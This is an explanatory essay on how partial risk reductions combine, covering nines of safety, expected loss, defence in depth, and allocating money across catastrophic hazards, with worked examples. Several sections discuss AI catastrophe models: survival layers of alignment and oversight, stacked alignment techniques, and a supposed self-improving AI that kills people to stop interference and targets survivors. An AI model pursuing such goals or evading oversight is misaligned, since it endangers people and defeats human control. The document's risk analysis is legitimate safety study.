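# How small risk reductions combine when measures against AI and other catastrophic risks are compared

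## What is a nine of safety, and how is expected risk calculated?

People who try to prevent rare disasters often have to choose between measures against very different dangers, such as an engineered pandemic and an accident with an advanced AI system. They commonly compare these measures by expected loss or by nines of safety. Expected loss is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do. Nines of safety describe only the probability, and each additional nine divides the chance of failure by ten. Although both start from the same probability, a measure that looks impressive in one can look trivial in the other.

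Take an invented system (it doesn't matter what kind) that has a 1% chance, in a year of operation, of causing a disaster that would kill one million people. The 1% is its failure probability: the chance that the bad outcome happens during a stated exposure, which here is one year. The expected loss is

0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths per year.

The figure of 10,000 deaths is an average over a very large number of years, in each of which either nobody dies or a million people do. The average lets us compare the system with, say, a hazard that reliably kills 10,000 people every year. A planner who cares only about expected deaths would treat the two as equally bad.

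Many planners care about more than the expected loss, and they can't tell from that single figure whether a danger is likely and small or unlikely and ruinous. Jacob Kaplan-Moss, writing about how companies describe their risks, compares a 1% chance of a security breach that would put a firm out of business with a 50% chance of a day-long outage. Both end up with the label "medium". He adds that replacing the label with "$1,000 of risk" would be no more helpful, because the reader still can't see which kind of danger it is. The simple remedy is to report the probability and the harm beside their product.

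### Relative and absolute reduction

Suppose a measure lowers the invented system's failure probability from 1% to 0.5%. Its relative reduction, the fraction of the existing risk that it removes, is one half. Its absolute reduction, the number of percentage points by which the risk falls, is 0.5. Both of these figures are accurate, so a seller might say that the measure cuts the risk in half, while someone who didn't want to pay for it could truthfully say that it raises the chance of a safe year from 99% to 99.5%. Expected deaths fall from 10,000 a year to 5,000.

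A relative reduction on its own can't settle a comparison between measures, because it leaves out the starting risk. Adam Howes (2020), in *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, sets a measure that halves a probability of 0.5 against one that halves a probability of 0.01. If survival has a fixed pay-off R, the first is worth 0.25R and the second 0.005R, fifty times less. With a million lives at stake in each case, that is 250,000 expected deaths avoided against 5,000. (Howes doubts that the pay-off really is fixed when the disaster is human extinction, since the value of surviving then depends on how long humanity goes on to last.) The general rule, for a harm that stays the same size, is

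expected deaths avoided = starting probability × relative reduction × deaths in the disaster.

The first two factors multiplied together are the absolute reduction.

### The definition of a nine

The mathematician Terence Tao (2021), in *Nines of Safety*, defines the unit by a formula:

nines of safety = −log₁₀(failure probability).

The base-ten logarithm of a number is the power to which ten must be raised to give that number. A 1% failure probability is 0.01, or ten to the power −2, so it equals two nines of safety. The name fits because the chance of safety, 99%, has two nines in it. Certain failure is zero nines, and perfect safety, which is never achieved in practice, would be infinitely many.

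| Chance of the safe outcome | Failure probability | Nines of safety | Expected deaths, if failure kills one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.3 | 500,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 1% | 2 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 3 | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 4 | 100 |

Halving the failure probability adds 0.3 nines, whatever the starting probability, because the scale measures relative rather than absolute reductions. An improvement of one percentage point can therefore add very different amounts. Going from 98% to 99% safe cuts the failure probability from 2% (1.7 nines) to 1% (2 nines), a gain of 0.3. Going from 50% to 51% safe cuts it from 50% (0.301 nines) to 49% (0.310 nines), a gain of about 0.01.

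One of Tao's readers asked why, if safety should be valued by expected cost, the step from 98% to 99% should count for so much more than the step from 50% to 51%. Tao replied that it depends on whether one compares costs in relative or absolute terms. In relative terms, an action with a 98% survival rate has twice the expected cost of one with a 99% rate, while a 50% rate has an expected cost only about 2% higher than a 51% rate. In absolute terms, both steps prevent the same number of expected deaths, which is 10,000 a year for the invented system.

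So a count of nines can't replace expected loss, though the two fit together neatly. Taking logarithms of the definition of expected loss gives

log₁₀(expected loss) = log₁₀(harm) − nines.

For the invented system, this gives 6 − 2 = 4, and ten to the fourth power is 10,000. Tao does a similar calculation for a reader who wanted one unit that also covered severity, so that a 10% chance of a cold could be compared with a one-in-a-million chance of death. Tao values a death at $1 million, which he admits is a crude guess based on the size of life insurance policies. A one-in-a-million chance of death, or six nines of safety, then has an expected cost of one dollar. Completing the comparison would also require a dollar value for a cold.

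The last column of the table shows that when the harm is fixed, each successive nine avoids a tenth as many expected deaths as the one before. Going from certain disaster to one nine avoids 900,000 expected deaths, the second nine avoids 90,000, the third 9,000, and the fourth 900. Howes was looking for a scale on which people should be willing to spend the same amount on every step. Nines are clearly not that scale if the goal is to reduce expected deaths. Howes ended up unsure whether to look for such a scale at all or simply to keep probabilities and outcomes separate.

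### Where the unit comes from

Engineers and metallurgists counted nines long before anyone applied them to catastrophes. Gold that is 99.99% pure is "four nines" gold. A computer service with one nine of availability runs 90% of the time and is down for about 72 hours a month. With five nines, it is down for at most 26 seconds a month. Metal dealers' older usage differs slightly from the logarithmic formula, because they call 99.95% "three nines five", which looks like 3.5 nines, while the formula gives 3.3.

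Tao proposed nines of safety in October 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and many of his examples concern masks and vaccines. He objects that the meaning of a percentage shifts with the context. Sixty per cent of the vote is a landslide, while a 60% chance of surviving an operation is alarming, though a share of the vote is not a probability. He gives a better comparison in one of his replies to readers. People happily use weather forecasts that are wrong 25% of the time (0.6 nines), but would refuse to board an aircraft that crashes 0.1% of the time (three nines). He rounds everything to a tenth of a nine because estimates of risk rarely justify more precision. He wants people to ask of a precaution "How many extra nines of safety does it add?" rather than whether it is certain to work. This is convenient because the nines of independent precautions can be added together.

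Others had devised similar scales. John Urquhart (2015), a pharmacologist, recalls in a letter that he and Klaus Heilmann proposed a "safety-degree scale" in the 1980s for educated people without actuarial training. The Paling scale, designed to put unfamiliar risks in perspective, is logarithmic. Medical Algorithms' *The Paling Perspective Scale for Presenting Risk* gives the formula as 6 minus the base-ten logarithm of the risk's denominator, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 scores 3 and a risk of 1 in a million scores 0. The scale runs in the opposite direction to nines of safety, and subtracting a Paling score from 6 gives the number of nines.

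The micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, is a linear alternative to nines. Gizmodo's *Yes, there is such a thing as a "unit" of death* traces it to Ronald Howard of Stanford University. A 1% chance of death is 10,000 micromorts, and halving the chance halves the number, so subtracting one figure from the other gives the absolute reduction. Nines are taught in AI safety, where Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, the textbook for the AISES course, has a section called "Nines of Reliability".

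### Log-odds

Some writers on extinction risk prefer log-odds, which are nearly equivalent to nines of safety for rare disasters. The odds of safety are the chance of the safe outcome divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, Diego Zamalloa-Chion (2025) uses base-ten log-odds to compare the risk thresholds of different fields. He gives the log-odds of 0.9999 as roughly 4 and notes that rounded log-odds roughly match the number of nines in the probability.

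A line of algebra shows why:

log-odds of safety = log₁₀(chance of safety) − log₁₀(failure probability) = nines + log₁₀(chance of safety).

The two scales differ by the logarithm of the chance of safety, which is nearly zero when safety is nearly certain. At 99% the log-odds are 1.996, against 2 nines, and at 90% they are 0.95, against 1 nine. At 50% the log-odds are exactly 0, against 0.3 nines. Below that the difference is large, because log-odds stretch both ends of the probability range, as Howes points out, whereas nines stretch only the safe end. Raising the chance of safety from 1% to 10% adds about one unit of log-odds but only 0.04 nines. The choice of scale makes no practical difference for the invented system, but it would matter to someone who thought a catastrophe more likely than not.

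### Whether it helps anyone but specialists

Tao's proposal got a mixed reception in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Some liked that it treats safety as a quantity people can build or buy more of. Others objected that a unit meant to help people who struggle with numbers needs a long explanation before they can use it. Many people who have heard of the Richter scale probably don't know that an earthquake of magnitude 6 produces waves ten times as large as one of magnitude 5. Saying "ten times safer" seems simpler, and it's unclear what a lay reader would do with 0.83 nines. A defender answered that expected value needs explaining too, which is fair, but that hardly shows that adding a second unfamiliar idea would help.

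Research on logarithmic scales mostly supports the sceptics. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey of professional ecologists in the United States in which 93% correctly interpreted graphs with linear scales, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) note that logarithmic charts are popular for very small risks, but that it is unclear whether people can use them to compare the sizes of risks. After surveying 5,520 people in the UK and interviewing members of the public and physicians, they advise giving mainly percentages, with an expected number out of 10,000, and drawing a linear scale cut off at a suitable point. An older review, *What do we know about communicating risk?*, is less critical. It mentions a test of scales like Paling's for the risks of blood transfusion, in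 which the visual display improved patients' knowledge as much as thorough written information did.

None of this research tested nines directly, and reading a graph is different from hearing that a system has gone from two nines to three. Still, ecologists struggle with the axes, so the public probably wouldn't find the spoken unit easy. "Ten times safer" is probably a better phrase for most audiences, provided the starting risk is also given. A fall from 10% to 1% and a fall from 0.01% to 0.001% both make something ten times safer, but with a million lives at stake, the first avoids 90,000 expected deaths and the second avoids 90. "One more nine" also leaves out the starting risk, which "from one nine to two" includes.

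### Nines of what, for whom, over how long?

A number of nines means nothing until someone states the exposure. Two nines per year and two nines per day are the same number on the scale, but if the invented system had a fresh 1% chance of disaster every day, it would be almost certain to fail within the year. Tao names two things that change the count: how long the exposure lasts and how many people share it. In one of his examples a person who catches COVID-19 has a 2% chance of dying, or 1.7 nines of safety. If an extended family of ten all catch it, and their fates are independent, the chance of at least one death is 18%, and the family has 0.7 nines. (Readers argued about the 2%, which varies enormously with age, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on it.)

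The choice of time unit can also mislead when hazards act at different speeds. Urquhart contrasts air travel, where a crash can kill someone within minutes of their first flight, with cigarettes, which usually take decades to kill. Risk per hour would be a natural measure for air travel but nearly useless for deciding whether to start smoking.

The number of nines also depends on whose safety is counted. The invented system has two nines per year against the disaster. If the million victims were drawn at random from the world's roughly eight billion people, any one person's chance of dying in the disaster this year would be 1% times 1 in 8,000, or about 1 in 800,000, which is 5.9 nines of safety. An official responsible for the system could correctly quote two nines, and a member of the public nearly six. The expected loss would be 10,000 deaths a year in both cases.

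## How do several partial safeguards combine?

Few measures against catastrophe work every time, so planners usually rely on several at once. Often a disaster can happen only if all of them fail. If the failures are also independent, meaning one safeguard failing doesn't change the chance that another fails, the failure probabilities multiply and the nines of safety add.

For example, the invented system has a 1% chance per year of killing a million people, so without safeguards it would cause a disaster in about 100 of 10,000 years. A safeguard that stops one disaster in five, such as an alarm that sometimes gives the operators time to shut the system down, would stop 20 of these disasters and let 80 through. A second safeguard that also stops one in five can act only on those 80. Because the two safeguards are independent, the second is as likely to stop a disaster that the alarm missed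 as any other, so it stops 16 and leaves 64. The chance of disaster is now 0.64% a year (1% × 0.8 × 0.8).

In general, let p be the chance of disaster with no safeguards, and let f₁, f₂ and so on be the chances that each safeguard fails. Then

failure probability with k safeguards = p × f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ.

Taking minus the base-ten logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

nines with k safeguards = −log₁₀ p − log₁₀ f₁ − log₁₀ f₂ − … − log₁₀ fₖ.

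Tao proves this for one precaution at a time. If an activity has k nines of safety and an independent precaution has l nines, the activity with the precaution has k + l nines, because the probability of harm is 10⁻ᵏ × 10⁻ˡ. A precaution that works 90% of the time therefore adds one nine, while one that works 20% of the time fails with probability 0.8 and adds 0.097 nines.

Tao also shows that an action that multiplies the probability of failure by a factor r, which epidemiologists call the relative risk, adds −log₁₀ r nines of safety. Seat belts roughly halve the chance of dying in a car accident, so r is 0.5 and they add 0.3 nines. Doubling the probability of failure removes 0.3 nines. For COVID-19, Tao assumes that masks cut transmission by a factor of about five, which adds 0.7 nines, and that social distancing does the same. With one more nine for a vaccine, the three measures add 2.4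 nines, which reduces the risk by a factor of about 250. Tao notes that this total assumes the measures are independent. Safeguards that share a weakness add less than the sum of their separate gains.

### Five measures that each remove 20% of the risk

Suppose the operators of the invented system can adopt five independent measures, each of which removes 20% of whatever risk remains.

| Measures in place | Chance of disaster per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected deaths avoided by the latest measure | Nines of safety |
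|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | – | 2 |
| 1 | 0.8% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2.097 |
| 2 | 0.64% | 6,400 | 1,600 | 2.194 |
| 3 | 0.512% | 5,120 | 1,280 | 2.291 |
| 4 | 0.410% | 4,096 | 1,024 | 2.388 |
| 5 | 0.328% | 3,277 | 819 | 2.485 |

The measures compound like repeated discounts, where a second 20% comes off an already reduced price. Each measure adds 0.097 nines but avoids fewer expected deaths than the one before, because less risk remains. Together they remove about two thirds of the risk. Gaining one full nine would take eleven such measures.

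The order in which the operators adopt the measures doesn't change the final risk, but it does change how many lives each measure appears to save. Suppose one measure halves the risk and another cuts it by 20%. If the halving comes first, expected deaths fall from 10,000 a year to 5,000 and then to 4,000, so the weaker measure appears to save 1,000 lives a year. If the weaker measure comes first, deaths fall to 8,000 and then to 4,000, so it appears to save 2,000. The total saving is 6,000 either way. Measured in nines, the weaker measure contributes 0.097 and the stronger one 0.301 in either order.

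Adding up the lives that separate projects claim to save can therefore give the wrong total, even if every claim is accurate. If each of the five teams in the table reported what its measure would achieve on its own, the claims would add up to 10,000 lives a year, but the true saving is 6,723. If each team instead reported how many more people would die without its measure, with the other four in place, the claims would add up to only 4,096.

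### Adding percentages, and dismissing what can fail

The claims of 10,000 lives contain a common error, which is to add the reductions together. Five reductions of 20% would then remove all of the risk, and six would remove 120% of it, which is impossible. Two independent measures that remove fractions a and b of the risk together remove a + b − ab, because the second can't stop what the first has already stopped. Two measures of 20% therefore remove 36%, not 40%. The error hardly matters when the fractions are small, since two measures of 1% together remove 1.99% and adding them gives 2%.

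Adding the reductions is right in one situation, when each measure removes a different part of the risk. Suppose the disaster could happen by five separate routes, each responsible for a fifth of the risk, and each measure closes one route completely. Then each measure removes 20% of the original risk, and all five together bring it to zero. (The last one removes 100% of the remaining risk.) A claim that a measure "cuts the risk by 20%" could mean that it partly blocks every route or that it closes one completely, so a planner has to find out which.

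People also make the opposite mistake, and dismiss a measure because it can fail. In the invented system, a safeguard that fails four times out of five still avoids 2,000 expected deaths a year if there is no other protection, and 819 if the other four measures are already in place. A committee that rejected each of the five because it probably wouldn't work would be right about the odds, but would leave expected deaths at 10,000 a year instead of 3,277. The measures might still not be worth their cost, but a high failure rate isn't enough to show that.

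### Slices of cheese

Safety specialists often explain this with the Swiss cheese model, which James Reason developed for accidents in organisations. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) describes each slice of cheese as a barrier, each hole as a way for the barrier to fail, and an arrow as the path to an accident. The accident happens only if the arrow passes through a hole in every slice. Tao applies his unit to the model by treating each nine as a slice with holes over 10% of its area. Each of the five measures above would then be a slice with holes over 80% of its area.

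Grossi illustrates the model with COVID-19. Governments could close borders and isolate arrivals, households could keep a sick member apart and send only one person out to shop, and individuals could wash their hands and wear masks. Much of the strength of this arrangement came from having different parties in charge of different slices, since closing a border doesn't affect whether someone washes their hands.

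### Layers of defence against extinction

The same multiplication works for stages that a disaster must pass through one after another. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the road to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting. Response keeps it from becoming global. Resilience means that some people live through a global catastrophe and can eventually rebuild. They write the chance that a given hazard causes extinction as

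p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the hazard gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience as well. Halving any one of the three halves p. They advise planners to ask which of the three they can halve most often, and not to compare absolute changes in them.

Some invented numbers show what goes wrong with absolute changes. Let c be 10%, g 50% and e 2%, so that p is 0.1%. Taking one percentage point off each in turn gives very different results:

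- c falls from 10% to 9%, and p falls to 0.09%
- g falls from 50% to 49%, and p falls to 0.098%
- e falls from 2% to 1%, and p falls to 0.05%

Taking a point off e has the largest effect because it cuts e in half, while the same reduction would cut c by only a tenth and g by only a fiftieth.

Some layers can be harder to improve than others. For a large asteroid, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think g is close to 1 and likely to stay there, because an impact big enough to be a catastrophe would almost certainly be a global one, with no smaller stage at which anyone could respond. Money is therefore better spent on deflecting asteroids beforehand and on securing food supplies for afterwards. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, they expect the cheap improvements to any one layer to run out, so a planner with a large enough budget should end up paying for all three.

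The same classification includes a case in which an AI system improves itself unexpectedly fast and then kills people so that they can't interfere with its goals. Resilience may be weak here because a hostile agent, unlike a pandemic, might anticipate survivors' plans and go after them. If e is near 1, nearly all the protection has to come from the other two layers.

Halving c, g or e is equally valuable only if the probability of extinction is all that counts. With the numbers above, the probability of a global catastrophe is c × g, or 5%, and most of the time such a catastrophe leaves survivors. Halving c lowers this probability to 2.5%, while halving e leaves it at 5%. Anyone who also cares about disasters that kill a large part of humanity, but not all of it, therefore has a reason, not reflected in c × g × e, to prefer prevention.

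### Four survival stories

Three philosophers have built a Swiss cheese model for AI alone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity might survive the next few thousand years of AI, and count extinction, near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as failing to survive. They describe four ways it could go well:

- technical plateau: scientific obstacles stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful
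- cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so
- alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity
- oversight: some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them

In this model, AI destroys humanity only if all four survival stories fail: technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight. This is like tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. Heads on any toss means humanity survives, and tails means moving on to the next coin. The probability of destruction is the chance that technical plateau fails, multiplied by the chance that cultural plateau fails given that technical plateau has failed, and so on for alignment and oversight, each given that all the earlier ones have failed.

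Because the "given that" makes the probabilities conditional, multiplying them gives the correct result however the safeguards' failures depend on each other. If the failures are independent, the conditions can be ignored and each safeguard's ordinary failure rate used instead.

Cappelen and colleagues run the calculation for several imaginary people. The table shows the chance each person assigns to each story, given that the earlier ones have failed. The last row gives the equivalent nines of safety.

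| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of destruction | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.88% | 65.61% |
| Nines of safety | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

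Disagreements about single layers compound into much larger disagreements about the total risk. The pessimist thinks each of the four layers is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. (The paper says that the optimist's chance of *survival* is 6,561 times higher, which can't be right because the pessimist still gives humanity a 34% chance. The optimist's chance of survival is a little under three times the pessimist's.) The paper also considers someone who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. The resulting chance of destruction runs from about 32% to 81%, though the paper gives the lower figure as 24%.

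They use the model to argue that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who is 80% sure that one of the two plateaus will hold still gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person also has to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight would then succeed. It seems fair to ask this of an optimist, but the argument doesn't show that the optimist is wrong.

Suppose a research programme could raise the chance of alignment by ten percentage points. For the moderate optimist, alignment's chance of failure falls from 50% to 40%, and the chance of destruction from 6.25% to 5%. For the pessimist, alignment's chance of failure falls from 90% to 80%, and the chance of destruction from 65.6% to 58.3%. The moderate optimist gains more nines (0.097 against 0.051), but the pessimist sees a larger absolute reduction (7.3 percentage points against 1.25). That larger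 reduction gives the pessimist more reason to fund the programme, despite thinking it will probably not save anyone.

The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. Grossi starts with the moderate optimist's four even chances and notes that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other, aligned AI systems. That kind of oversight fails if alignment fails. If it accounts for half of oversight's 50% chance of working, oversight has only a 25% chance of working once alignment has failed, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to 9.375%. Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly 33%, but it is an increase of 50%.

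Leaving out a layer has the opposite effect and makes the estimated risk too high. In a reply to the paper, the philosopher Leonard Dung objected that humanity might survive in ways the paper doesn't list. For instance, there might be many superhuman AI systems, with the aligned ones holding back the rest. Any further layer with some chance of working multiplies the total by a number below one, so the product for the original four layers is only an upper bound on the risk. In a reply to their critics in December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party, where illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of the reasons for staying away.

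The party comparison is reassuring only if we know the ways of surviving superhuman AI about as well as we know the reasons people miss parties. Grossi shows how much the result depends on the list of layers. Adding one layer with an even chance of working lowers the moderate optimist's 6.25% to 3.125%, and adding four instead of one lowers it to 0.39%. Someone who gives every layer a 50% chance of working can reach almost any total by choosing how many layers to name. Each layer therefore needs its own evidence, and multiplying guesses introduces further errors.

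### Pressing at every point

Because of the multiplication rule, some people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do) to kill everyone by default want to intervene at every point on the way to that disaster. They want to influence treaties, government programmes, philanthropists, academic opinion, the training of students and public attitudes.

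Suppose five events must all happen for AGI to cause a catastrophe, and each has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The catastrophe then has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Each event can usually come about in several ways. If one funder refuses to support a line of research, another may step in, and if one group of researchers gives up, a rival may succeed. Making an event somewhat less likely is therefore fairly easy, because some of these ways are easy to block, but making it unlikely is very hard.

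Reducing the probability of each of the five events from 90% to 80% lowers the probability of catastrophe to 33%. Getting the same result from a single event would require reducing its probability from 90% to 50%. If the first ten points are easy to remove and the next thirty are hard, spreading the effort works better. A measure that looks too weak to bother with on its own can be one of five that together remove nearly half of the risk.

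The argument is sound if all five events are necessary for the catastrophe. If the catastrophe could happen without one of them, making that event less likely would reduce the risk by less than the product suggests. The argument also doesn't justify trying every plan, because many do nothing and some do harm. For example, trying to interest a government in the dangers of AGI could persuade it to invest in building it. A plan that raises the risk has a relative risk above one, so it subtracts nines even when combined with many good plans.

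### Ten techniques that each fail one time in ten

Multiplying the failure probabilities of safeguards seems to reduce risk most when each safeguard is already fairly good. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) contrast two ways of making AI systems safe: looking for a single, extremely dependable technique, and defence in depth, which stacks several fallible techniques, any of which would be enough if it worked. They note that OpenAI lists defence in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind invokes it in addressing the misuse of AI.

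One example compares a single technique that fails one time in 100 with a stack of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the ten fail independently, the probability that they all fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The stack therefore gives ten nines of safety, compared with two for the single technique. Under the same assumption, two of the weaker techniques would match the single one, and three would all fail together only a tenth as often as it fails.

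Dung and Mai present this as an idealised case and doubt that real alignment techniques fail independently. The ten nines also depend on how good each technique is. Ten independent measures that each stop the danger 20% of the time would together let it through 10.7% of the time, which is slightly worse than one technique that fails one time in ten.

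## Which risk reduction is worth paying for first?

Nines are a good way to count safeguards against one hazard but a bad way to choose between hazards. Suppose two disasters would each kill a million people. One measure cuts the chance of the first disaster from 10% to 5%, which adds 0.3 nines. Another measure, at the same price, cuts the chance of the second from 0.1% to 0.001%, which adds two nines. The first measure removes 5 percentage points of risk and avoids 50,000 expected deaths, while the second removes 0.099 points and avoids 990. Even eliminating the second disaster would avoid only 1,000 expected deaths, so no improvement to the second measure could make it match the first.

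Since every nine removes 90% of the risk it starts from, a nine on the 10% risk removes a hundred times as much risk as a nine on the 0.1% risk. The second measure would be the better buy only if the disaster it addresses were more than fifty times as deadly as the other. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company whose extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if the danger is high and from 25% to 14% if it is lower. The high-danger case has the larger fall in percentage points (24 against 11) but the smaller gain in nines (0.17 against 0.25).

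A planner who wants to save lives should rank measures by expected deaths avoided per dollar. If the catastrophes would each kill the same number of people, ranking by percentage points of risk reduction per dollar gives the same order.

### How many nines to buy

Nines are more useful for deciding how far to go against a single hazard. Suppose each additional nine costs the same amount, c, and the disaster would do L dollars of harm. With n nines, a government bears

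total cost = c × n + L × 10⁻ⁿ.

The first term is the money spent on safety, and the second is the expected loss that remains. The total is lowest where a little more safety costs exactly as much as it saves, which is where the slope of the total is zero:

c − L × ln 10 × 10⁻ⁿ = 0, so n = log₁₀(L × ln 10 / c).

Here ln 10 is the natural logarithm of ten, about 2.3, and comes from taking the slope of 10⁻ⁿ. If the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm and each nine costs $10 billion, the best number of nines is log₁₀(2,303), or about 3.4.

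| Nines | Spending ($ billion) | Expected loss remaining ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 3.4 | 33.6 | 4.3 | 38.0 |
| 4 | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.1 | 50.1 |

The total barely changes between three nines and four, so a government that could buy only whole nines would lose little by stopping at three. Any nines already in place count towards the 3.4, so the government should buy 1.4 more if the hazard starts with two, and none if it starts with four.

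A disaster a thousand times as harmful justifies only three more nines, because the formula takes the logarithm of the harm. Spending rises from $33.6 billion to $63.6 billion, slightly less than double. The remaining expected loss is $4.3 billion in both cases, because at the best number of nines it always equals c divided by ln 10. Counting the value of a very long future can raise L by far more than a thousandfold.

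This assumes that the fourth nine costs no more than the first. It will often cost more, since people tend to take the cheap precautions first. Suppose each nine costs twice as much as the one before: $10 billion, $20 billion, $40 billion and so on. For the $10 trillion disaster, the third nine avoids $90 billion of expected loss for $40 billion, but the fourth would avoid only $9 billion for $80 billion, so the government stops at three. For the disaster a thousand times worse, it stops at five, because the sixth nine would avoid $90 billion for $320 billion. The larger harm therefore justifies two extra nines instead of three. If each nine costs ten times as much as the last, the larger harm justifies only one extra nine.

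A fixed price per nine also means that, among hazards that would do equal harm, money should go first to the most probable one until its probability has fallen to that of the next. With risks of 10% and 0.1%, the first two nines should both go to the 10% risk, lowering it to 0.1%.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a different default in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risks, which are risks of catastrophes, such as extinction, that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, he would divide the money in proportion to the size of each risk. The 0.1% risk would then get about 1% of the money from the start. This split is exactly right if every doubling of the money spent on a hazard removes the same further fraction of its original risk, so that the first dollars achieve far more than later ones. *A critique of The Precipice*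 objects that Ord puts great effort into estimating the probabilities but hardly tries to estimate how far money can lower them. The objection seems fair, because the two matter equally. If one hazard is a hundred times as probable as another, but a dollar removes only a thousandth as large a fraction of its risk, the dollar reduces total risk more when spent on the less probable hazard.

### Separate hazards, one extinction

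The calculations above add up the harm from different disasters, which makes sense if each would kill a million people. Extinction can happen only once. If either of two independent hazards would cause it, humanity survives only by escaping both, so

chance of survival = (1 − first risk) × (1 − second risk).

Suppose the risks are 90% and 10%.

| Hazards removed | Chance of survival | Gain |
|---|---|---|
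| Neither | 10% × 90% = 9% | – |
| The 10% hazard | 10% | 1 point |
| The 90% hazard | 90% | 81 points |
| Both | 100% | 91 points |

Removing the larger hazard is 81 times as valuable as removing the smaller one, even though the larger hazard is only nine times as likely to strike. Out of 100 possible futures, the larger hazard strikes in 90, the smaller in ten, and both in nine. Removing only the larger hazard therefore rescues 81 futures, while removing only the smaller one rescues one. If someone has already removed the larger hazard, removing the smaller one rescues all ten futures in which it strikes. Ord discusses this effect in Appendix D of *The Precipice*.

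Safeguards against the same hazard make each other less valuable, because each leaves less risk for the next to remove. In a hypothetical example from Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, safer laboratory research and a network that monitors water for unfamiliar pathogens would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Whichever came first would remove 0.5 percentage points, and the other would remove only 0.25. Either measure would still make work on separate hazards more valuable.

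A planner also cannot add up nines across separate hazards. If one hazard has a 1% chance of causing extinction (two nines) and another has a 0.1% chance (three nines), the combined risk is 1.099%, or 1.96 nines, slightly fewer than for the larger risk alone. An extra nine against the smaller risk raises the total to 2.00 nines, while an extra nine against the larger risk raises it to 2.70.

When risks are this low, removing one hardly changes the value of removing another. Removing the 0.1% hazard raises the chance of survival by 0.099 percentage points if the 1% hazard is still there and by 0.1 points if it isn't. The effect is also small with Ord's much higher estimates for the next hundred years, which Shulman and Thornley combine into a total of 17%: 10% for AI, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Cutting the AI risk by one percentage point would raise the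 chance of escaping all three by 0.92 points, and the same cut to the pandemic risk would raise it by 0.86. This 8% difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the three estimates.

The choice matters much more to someone who thinks one of the hazards will probably strike. The pessimist in Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model puts the risk from AI at 65.6%. With that figure in place of Ord's 10%, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point still adds 0.92 points to the chance of survival, but cutting the pandemic risk by one point adds only 0.33. If survival is all that counts, the pessimist should put AI first even if each point off the pandemic risk costs half as much.

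### Dividing $100 million between three hazards

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), Elga, Zhu and Griffiths tested whether people allow for this multiplication. Each of their 2,072 US participants played the director of an organisation that works to reduce existential risk. The director had an imaginary $100 million to divide among projects against three independent disasters, and had to minimise the probability that at least one of them would happen. For each disaster, participants saw its probability and how far the full budget would lower it. Each participant solved six problems from a set of 120 and explained their choices in writing. The researchers drew the probabilities at random from between 1% and 99%, and the full budget could never eliminate a disaster.

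The best solution depends on a ratio that Elga and colleagues call complacency. It is the current chance of surviving a hazard, s, divided by a, the amount that the whole budget would add to that chance. A low ratio means that money can multiply the chance of survival several times over. The director should start with the hazard that has the lowest ratio. Spending on it raises its ratio, and once this has caught up with the next lowest, the director should divide further money equally between the two so that they rise together. If the money reaches k hazards in the end, each of them gets

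share of the budget = 1/k + (average s/a of the k hazards − its own s/a).

For example, suppose there are two hazards. Humanity has a 20% chance of surviving the first, and the full budget would add 40 points, so the ratio is 0.5. It has a 30% chance of surviving the second, and the full budget would add 30 points, so the ratio is 1. The first hazard should get 75% of the money and the second 25%. The chance of surviving both is then 50% × 37.5%, or 18.75%. An even split would give 18%, as would spending everything on the first hazard.

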